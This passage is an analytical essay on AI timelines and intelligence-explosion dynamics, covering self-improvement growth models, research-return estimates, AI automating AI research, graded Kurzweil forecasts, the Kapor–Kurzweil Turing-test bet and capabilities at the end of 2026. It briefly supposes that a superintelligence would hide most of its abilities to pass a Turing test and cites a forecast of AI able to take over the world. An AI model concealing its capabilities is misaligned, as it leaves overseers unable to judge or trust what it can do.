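"Never" is a much stronger claim than "not soon". If the chance that someone builds ASI were one in a thousand every year, the chance that it had arrived would be about 63 percent after a thousand years and more than 99 percent after five thousand. For "never" to be likely, the yearly chance has to be zero or fall so quickly that the total over all future years stays small. If the chance were 1 percent in the first decade and halved in every decade after that, the total would stay below 2 percent.

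Anyone who claims that superintelligence will never arrive needs to identify a permanent obstacle. A law of physics or a theorem could be one, if it applied to every kind of machine and limited performance as well as understanding. Human extinction would also prevent superintelligence, as would a ban that nobody ever broke or repealed. Diminishing returns might too, if they set in before machines reached that level. The computer scientist Toby Walsh's arguments against runaway growth would not be enough by themselves, because machines could surpass humans slowly.

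The claim that nobody has shown superintelligence is near can be true even if nothing prevents it. The claim is about evidence, and it could be true the year before superintelligence arrived. Bar-Hillel's fallacy supports this kind of claim, as does most of the history Dreyfus told in 2012. To argue for a permanent obstacle, he had to rely on his older arguments about relevance and the body. Those would have to hold against every program anyone could write, and by his own account they would still not rule out a machine built more like a brain.

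## Does each further step get harder faster than ability grows?

The exponential optimists and the difficulty skeptics agreed that better machines help people build better machines. Many on both sides also accepted that improvements get harder to find. They disagreed about which effect is stronger. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implies that the help from better machines grows faster than the difficulty, while the complexity brake described by Allen and Greaves implies the opposite.

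One equation covers both views:

dI/dt = k·I^r

Here, I is the ability of the best AI systems, t is time in years, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r measures how far added ability outweighs added difficulty. If r is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and ability grows exponentially. If r is below 1, doubling ability less than doubles the pace. Ability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year, and in the long run it grows as a power of time, such as t². If r is above 1, doubling ability more than doubles the pace, and ability reaches infinity at a definite date.

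Starting from I = 1, the solution for any r except 1 is

I = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1 − r))

and for r = 1 it is I = exp(kt). With k = 0.1, every system starts out improving at 10 percent a year:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

The figures in the last column become infinite in year 20. But after two years the highest and lowest figures differ by only 2 percent, and nobody can measure intelligence that precisely. Optimists and skeptics could therefore both find support in the same early record.

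The exponent also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, pointed out that exponential growth becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence by its logarithm. But a runaway in finite time, in which ability passes every level before a certain date, remains one on any scale that has no upper limit.

### Naam's quadratic problem

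The novelist Ramez Naam argued for a low r in two 2014 blog posts, which Gwern Branwen quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam's example was chemistry. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules was still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even the fastest, least accurate methods need four times the work for a problem twice as large. Naam wrote that if designing a mind is like this, a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design one only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

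The 70 percent figure comes from assuming that a mind of ability N takes N² units of effort to design. If a machine of ability 2 can supply 2 units, the best mind it can build has ability √2, or about 1.4, which is 70 percent of its own. But by the same rule, the original team, with 1 unit of effort, could have built only a mind of ability 1, and Naam had supposed that it built one of ability 2. For 1 unit to produce a mind of ability 2, a mind of ability N must take N²/4 units. The machine can then build a mind of ability √8, or about 2.8, which is better than itself. The next two have abilities of about 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones approach 4.

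Naam's second post began from an assumption like this, that a mind of ability 1 can create one of ability 2. A reader, Paul Baumbart, had worked out what would happen if difficulty grew in several different ways. In almost every case where difficulty rose faster than ability, the ability of successive minds levelled off. So despite the slip, the argument still supports a ceiling on ability, but not the claim that machines would build worse ones.

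Gwern objected that a machine could always "design" one as intelligent as itself by copying itself, with little effort. Building on an existing design also removes the ceiling. Naam's machines each design a successor from nothing, whereas engineers usually start from the last design and have to do only the additional work. Going from ability 2 to ability N then takes N²/4 − 1 units. With 2 units the machine reaches √12, or about 3.5, and the next two generations reach 5.1 and 6.8. Each generation adds a little less than 2, so ability keeps growing without limit.

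That is r = 0 in the equation, or linear growth. If the total effort needed to reach ability I grows as I^p, and machines supply effort in proportion to their ability, then r = 2 − p. Quadratic difficulty (p = 2) gives linear growth, difficulty proportional to ability (p = 1) gives exponential growth, and a runaway requires p below 1. Naam was right that quadratic difficulty would prevent an explosion, but he took the exponent from chemistry, and nobody had measured it for the design of minds.

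Gwern also questioned the comparison with hard computing problems. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people often need only a good answer in an ordinary case. For example, finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a standard intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Naam had also assumed that the machine's resources would stay fixed, but a capable machine might obtain more computers.

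Another novelist, William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agreed with Naam that no machine would leap to superintelligence in days, because testing improvements would take too long. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and would try 1,000 improvements to itself, each taking ten hours to train and two to check. One round would take 1.4 years. But Hertling thought copying might matter more than redesign. If Moore's law continued, the same AI would need 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. The world could then hold an enormous number of fast human-level minds, even if r was low.

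### Walsh and Benthall

Walsh gave six arguments against a runaway, and two of them bear directly on r. One was that AI research had usually found easy gains first and then struggled. He imagined a system whose gains halve with each generation. If the first gain is 50 percent of the system's original ability, the next is 25 percent and the one after that 12.5, so the system never gets beyond double that ability. This is a stronger claim than a low r, because the equation has no ceiling for any value of r. Supporting it requires some evidence of a limit. Slowing gains aren't enough, because percentage gains also slow when r is 0.5.

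Walsh also argued that being good at a task differs from being good at improving at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but it had not improved itself. People had done that, with difficulty. If machines contribute nothing to their own improvement, the pace doesn't depend on I, and r is 0. This was a fair description of 2016, but it no longer is, because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

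Walsh still expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, so an early date doesn't require a high r. The arguments also don't settle whether to expect a singularity. Yampolskiy (2017) had made similar points in *The Singularity May Be Near* a year before Walsh, but leaned towards expecting one.

Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) started from Bostrom's formula, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year, as in the r = 0 case.

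Benthall then took prediction as a central part of intelligence and asked whether resistance would rise. A program can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Its accuracy can't go beyond perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. It can't reason its way to better starting assumptions, because in his model these are whatever it believes before seeing any data. It has to get data from the outside world.

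Benthall's argument is a good reason to expect that an isolated program would eventually stall, but it doesn't show how much the program could improve first. In the production-planning problem that Kurzweil cited against Allen, better methods alone had brought a 43,000-fold gain in fifteen years. Benthall said that his argument wasn't decisive. He wanted people to worry less about a program improving itself and more about who controls data and computers.

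### Yudkowsky's reactor

A year before Naam's posts, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the question as one about returns on investment, asking whether a machine that puts its intelligence into becoming more intelligent gets back enough to do so again. He illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a few of the neutrons come from atoms that break down after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the return on each round and the time each round takes.

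Yudkowsky thought the returns for AI would be high. It didn't take evolution ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as we might expect if each step in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. And people have made all their advances since the invention of farming without being able to use the gains to make their brains larger or faster, which a machine could do.

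Three species are very few data points, though, and his second point shows that machines would have an extra feedback loop, but not how strong it would be. Yudkowsky also listed evidence for the opposite view, such as the fact that chess programs need exponentially more computing to gain a constant number of rating points. He presented the question as open and wanted each side to say which observations would prove it wrong.

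Gwern argued that even if returns diminish, this might not matter much. We have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat and may not be 113 times as clever, but only we have changed the planet. Small advantages also accumulate. By his figures, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94 percent against the strongest human player in single games, but win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This suggests that even slow growth in ability could matter, but it is not a reason to expect fast growth.

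### Ideas that are getting harder to find

Economists have measured how much harder research becomes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known work, by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists in 2020. They found, as Allen and Greaves would have expected, that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development had taken substantially more researchers over time.

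It doesn't follow that r is below 1. The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors, had introduced a model in 1995 that separates the effects:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ measures how much a larger workforce helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom's finding means β is above zero, so the percentage growth rate of technology keeps falling if the number of researchers stays fixed.

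But if AI does the research, the number of researchers isn't fixed. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so L is proportional to A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes this substitution, and the result is the equation this section began with:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

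So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth runs away if λ is greater than β. Harder ideas slow the process, but the extra researchers may more than make up for it.

Most economists report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. This ratio differs from the exponent r but passes 1 at the same point. It measures how fast software improves relative to how fast the research effort behind it grows. The ratio is above 1 if doubling the effort to date more than doubles the software's efficiency. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for several branches of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Ege Erdil and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for chess programs in 2024.

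| Software | Central estimate of λ/β | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months, and estimated the ratio at between 1 and 4. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) called the evidence inconclusive but the possibility plausible enough to prepare for.

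Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, assuming that AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Software quality would become infinite less than two months later, so the model must break down before then.

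The estimate of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious, because Jones's model normally assumes that λ is at most 1. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues suggest that such estimates may be too high because they credit researchers with gains that came from the rapid growth in computing power over the same period.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. No number of first-year students can replace a great researcher. In his model, AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and take over new ones quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the overall speed. If machines do nine-tenths of a job instantly but people take as long as before on the rest, the job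 gets only ten times faster. If AI takes over new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers have to do more work.

Each condition has its own ratio, and both ratios must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the ratio for new tasks at 3.45, using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He estimates the ratio for efficiency at 1.07, because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. The range around each estimate extends well below 1. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible values, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, but it does show that the data give little reason to favour either side.

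### What more researchers can't speed up

All these estimates leave out the computers AI researchers need to run experiments, and including them could reverse the conclusion. More efficient software doesn't supply more chips. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing accounts for about two-thirds of what goes into research at a leading company. If so, doubling only the number of researchers multiplies research output by 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase, and the returns fall to a third of the estimates above. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, both well below the threshold.

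Researchers might get round the shortage of computing power by running smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily research labor can replace computing, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The two can replace each other fairly easily in their basic model, but not in a second model where useful experiments grow along with the largest AI systems. The same data therefore fit either an intelligence explosion or a slowdown, depending on whether small experiments show what will work at full size.

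Experiments and training also take time, but in the equation every gain feeds back immediately. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, ability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains. If gains in the table's r = 1.5 case feed back only once a year, ability is 34 after 19 years instead of 400, and 53 in year 20, when the smooth curve becomes infinite. It still passes 400 in year 23, so a fixed delay rules out the mathematical singularity but postpones the dramatic growth by only a few years.

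### AI that works on AI

By 2026 AI was doing some of the research itself, so researchers no longer had to rely on evidence from chess programs and fossils. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

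Research involves deciding what to try as well as writing code. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems now predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. This could help with the shortage of computers, since a researcher who chooses better needs to run fewer experiments. It is less clear whether the advantage carries over to the very large experiments that matter most in Whitfill and Wu's second model. One automated system also came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference.

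These findings refute the idea that AI can't contribute to its own improvement, but they are much weaker evidence about r. A speed-up at one moment shows how fast progress is then, but r depends on how the pace changes as ability grows, so we need to measure the pace at two or more levels of ability. If ability doubles and the pace of improvement rises by 41 percent, r is 0.5. If the pace doubles, r is 1, and if it rises 2.8-fold, r is 1.5. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly argues that a self-improving system's gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration.

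Even two points can mislead, because the companies were also hiring people and buying chips. Suppose this spending makes k grow by 10 percent a year. Ability then eventually grows exponentially, at about 20 percent a year, even if r is only 0.5. So ability can double rapidly even if the loop would fade once the spending stopped. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation were not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, though newer systems were probably getting close.

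Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run experiments that separate these causes. One would randomly assign teams different computing budgets and measure how much each team improves the software. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second needs enough computing power to train a leading model, so only a few companies could run it in full.

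## How the dated forecasts have turned out

We can already check some of the forecasts in this debate because their dates have passed. Ray Kurzweil made more of them than anyone else. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and some for 2029 and 2099.

Armstrong and colleagues tested Kurzweil's list of predictions for 2009 by splitting it into 172 statements for nine volunteers to judge. Each volunteer judged at least ten statements in random order, and one judged them all, for a total of 531 judgments. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, since Kurzweil had plainly chosen 2009 only because it was ten years ahead. In a later test, 34 other volunteers made 3,078 judgments of 105 statements about 2019.

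| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Couldn't decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

For 2009, 42 percent of the judgments were favourable and 46 percent unfavourable. Armstrong and his coauthors found this impressive because many of the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. One was that people would be using the internet's idle computing power to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But the volunteers didn't judge another forecaster's predictions from 1999 for comparison, so we don't know what an ordinary score would be.

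The 2019 predictions did much worse. The volunteers unanimously rejected five of them, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional images. The one they rated highest was that there would still be a human underclass, and the next was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a major political issue. Two more seem to have come true a year late, when the pandemic moved most teaching and meetings online. The technology had been ready for years, but people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

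Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored his predictions for 2009 far higher, at 102 out of 108 and, in a later count, 127 out of 147, or 86 percent. A writer he mentored still uses the 86 percent figure in the headline of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. A reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that the gap may partly be explained by how the two sides divided the text into predictions. They may also have read its grammar differently. "Computers are embedded in clothing" is true if it means that some clothing contains a computer, but false if it means that clothing usually does. Armstrong and colleagues drew the harsher conclusion that Kurzweil makes poor use of feedback and that his model deserves more trust than his judgement.

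Some of his defenders say he is right about what will happen and merely early. If he is always about ten years early, his predictions for 2029 should come true around 2039. If everything instead takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true around 2059, because 2029 was thirty years ahead when he wrote. His predictions for 2019 should help to distinguish these cases, because they would be mostly true by 2029 in the first case and only by 2039 in the second.

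### The hardware fell behind the curve

Kurzweil's fitted formula gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026, and about half that for 2025. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 graphics card at a list price of $1,999. It does roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training neural networks. Nvidia advertises 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for 4-bit numbers, using a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. So $1,000 bought between 10¹⁴ and 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is 30 to 500 times less than the formula gives for 2025. Kurzweil's curve reaches those two levels in 2016 and 2020.

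The units don't match exactly. Kurzweil counted each calculation at a neural network connection as one, but it takes a multiplication and an addition, which chip makers count as two operations. Correcting for this would double the shortfall. But he also used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2000 was worth nearly twice as much as in 2025, so the two corrections roughly cancel. The coarse 4-bit figure is probably closer to the simple, brain-like calculations he had in mind.

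The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) had already found a gap of about a thousandfold for that year. It used an Apple desktop computer for the comparison, which exaggerates the gap because graphics chips do this kind of arithmetic far more cheaply.

The shortfall arose mainly because the growth rate stopped rising. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), they found that speed per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the chips that machine-learning researchers use. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time was down to 1.2 years in 2000 and should have reached 11 months by 2023. If speed per dollar keeps doubling every two years or so, $1,000 will first buy the computing capacity he estimated for a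 human brain between about 2032 and 2041, instead of in 2023 as he forecast.

Kurzweil doesn't seem to regard this as a failure. In an interview with Science Friday about his later book, he called the growth of computing "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and said it put human-level AI on track for 2029. In 2001, though, he had stressed that his line bent upward. He also said in the interview that matching human ability would take about a trillion calculations per second, 20,000 times less than his 2001 estimate.

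The delay mattered less than his argument implies, because nobody built the leading AI systems on $1,000 machines. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Cheaper chips account for only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Software also improved quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 13-fold a year.

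### The route he didn't favour

Kurzweil had hoped to get the software by copying the brain, and expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts quotes his 2005 claim that databases of brain scans and models were doubling in size about once a year. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain, working from very thin slices much as he had described. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and Kurzweil put the human brain at 100 billion, which is a little over 19 doublings more. Even at one doubling a year, a human wiring diagram would not be ready until the 2040s, and it would still not be a working model of the brain.

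Language models came from Kurzweil's other plan, teaching neural networks to read, and didn't require the brain science that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. His date for human-level AI is still plausible partly because he overestimated how much it depended on understanding the brain.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002, Mitch Kapor predicted that "by 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test", and Kurzweil bet that one would. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, which was its first of this kind.

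Alan Turing left many details of his test open, so the two men needed rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*. Each man sits on a committee of three or sends someone in his place, and they choose a third member whose views fall between theirs. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the three humans and the computer, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. Everyone may lie about their life. The humans must be unenhanced by the standards of 2001.

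The computer has to do two things to pass:

1. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four contestants from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three humans.

This is a hard test even for a perfect imitator. Suppose the judges can't tell the difference, so they rank the four at random and call whichever they put last a machine. The computer then meets both conditions in 9 trials out of 16, or about 56 percent. Each session has at least three trials, and the rules don't make it clear how many the computer has to pass. With three trials, a perfect imitator would succeed 92 percent of the time if it had to pass only one, and 18 percent of the time if it had to pass all three. The committee can settle the details, so its third member may matter a good deal.

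Kapor gave his reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning *Jeopardy!*, because these depend on storing and recalling facts. But he argued that people's bodies, senses and emotions shape what they can think and say, and that most of what we know from experience is tacit and has never been written down. He therefore thought that machines that learned by reading, as Kurzweil wanted, would miss most of what a judge could ask about. He also doubted that the brain is a kind of computer, and pointed out that scientists had once compared it to a telephone switchboard.

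Urban grouped Kapor with the people who thought Kurzweil underestimated the problem, but Kapor's reasons are much closer to Dreyfus's. They suggest that no amount of reading would enable a machine to fool a judge. Kapor even wrote that it was impossible to foresee "when, or even if" a machine would do so.

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil agreed that most experience isn't book learning, and called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by watching a vast amount of human interaction online. He admitted that a computer would have the harder task of defending an invented life story rather than a real one.

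### Turing tests since 2025

In June 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test in five-minute conversations. Kurzweil could have declared an early victory in his bet, but Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reports that he declined to claim the money.

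The evidence from language models is much stronger. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes experiments in which a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 percent of the time. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 did about as well as the humans, at 56 percent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fooled judges 23 percent of the time.

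Both language models were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Judges took them for the human less often without that persona, 36 percent of the time for GPT-4.5 and 38 percent for LLaMa. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that the researchers later tried fifteen-minute conversations, three times as long as before, with 205 new participants. Judges still took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time.

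A Finnish experiment in May 2026 addressed two likely objections to claims that a chatbot can pass as human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used a language with much less training text than English and had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for the task. They expected it to fail. After games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and 3 were undecided.

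The judges tended to assume that whoever wrote in colloquial Finnish was the human, and this led to more wrong answers than right ones. Judges who asked about memories and feelings, or who looked for the known weaknesses of language models, did better. This matters for the bet because a committee can choose judges who know what to look for.

The Finnish result is also less conclusive than the length of the games suggests. The median judge asked only five questions. With 33 definite answers, the results are compatible with judges whose true accuracy is two in three. Segersven and Henttonen had decided beforehand that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a small experiment.

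The paper also mentions an earlier test among rock climbers, which seems to support Kapor's position. The model got the facts and slang of climbing right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing.

So Kapor was wrong to think it nearly unimaginable that a machine could impersonate a person, but none of these experiments meets the terms of his bet. The bet stays open until the end of 2029 unless a computer passes first. Forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the prediction site Metaculus have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 percent, which seems reasonable given how well machines already do and how much time is left.

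A win would be weaker evidence of intelligence than both men assumed in 2002. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Judges took small mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. A machine that answered every question perfectly would reveal that it was a machine, so a superintelligence would have to hide most of what it could do to pass.

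### The skeptics' test cases

The difficulty skeptics named many things that computers couldn't do, and computers can now do most of them. Language models can explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance and can translate the sentence about the electrician that Google mistranslated in 2015. AI has also made progress in theoretical computer science, the field that gave Scott Aaronson his main reason for expecting a very long wait. In October 2026, in *The Mathocalypse*, he reported that OpenAI's AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the field's central open problems. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is intractable.

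Gary Marcus has been more willing than most skeptics to put money on specific tests. After Elon Musk said in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. He named five tasks, and would lose if AI could do at least three by the end of the period:

- watch a film and explain what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
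- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language;
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk didn't accept Marcus's bet. AI has come very close to the last task. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof of a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and translating that proof into the checking language Lean took only a day. Whether AI can do the coding task depends on how strictly one reads "reliably" and "bug-free". The cooking task is the furthest off. Marcus might already have lost under a generous reading of the terms, but under a strict one he could stay ahead for years.

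At the end of 2024 Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks they listed by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. Three of the tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, each with little or no human help. AI can't reach eight without doing at least one of these. Marcus could therefore win even if AI had become better than most people at most things, so his winning would be weak evidence that AGI was far away.

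### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The research organisation METR measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, mostly in software. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

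Freelance work is a broader test. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) has AI agents attempt real projects that clients had paid people to do, and scores them by the share of projects on which their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. Jones and Bergen published their result that same year, so passing for human turned out to be much easier than doing freelance work to a professional standard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

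Progress has been fastest in mathematics. Besides the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, AI proved in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on the same day.

Nobody has yet built ASI as defined here. Even the best agent still does worse than a professional on most of the freelance projects, but in a few areas, including parts of mathematics, AI has done what the best humans had failed to do for decades. Ernest Davis expected roughly this pattern when he objected to measuring intelligence on a single scale. None of the AI fellows whom Oren Etzioni polled in 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right about that.

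Some people in the industry already use the word "singularity". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, writes that Silicon Valley's leaders think we have entered a period when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. That is close to what Vinge meant by the word, and it could be true before any machine is superintelligent. But it is hard to test, because people have long complained that they couldn't keep up.

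### The dates people give now

In September 2026 Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity by 2045, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report on itmania.hu. He was once among the boldest forecasters, but some professional forecasters now predict earlier dates than he does.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a level close to superintelligence, before 2028. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent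 chance that AI could replace the best researchers before 2029. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026) reports that another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, but that estimate doesn't show whether research will keep getting faster. Forecasts that shift by years in a single update may also shift back later.

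People who predict very near dates have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve well-known predictions and had graded five by August 2026. The only correct one was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed. Five is a very small sample, and a site that selects the most attention-grabbing predictions will probably end up with the least careful ones.

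The best case for a later date is that the measurements come largely from mathematics and software, where progress has been fastest. In those fields a computer can often check the answer and a model can practise millions of times. Running a company or treating a patient gives slower and more ambiguous feedback. METR does find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this is a reason to expect slower progress there rather than a halt, and it doesn't depend on there being any task that AI will never do.

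Reliability is another reason for caution, since a time horizon is the length of task a system completes half the time. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a twenty-step project without a mistake only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent a step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice them, and a system that could do the same wouldn't need to be nearly as accurate at each step.

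If the computing power a dollar buys grows by only a factor of 1.4 a year, sustaining the growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured requires another factor of about three each year, mostly from higher spending. If spending tripled every year, the cost of a $1 billion training run would rise to $243 billion in five years and more than $2 trillion in seven. Long before then, companies would have to find much more efficient methods or accept slower growth. Toby Ord's median forecast of 2038 for AI that could take over the world is easier to understand given these costs.

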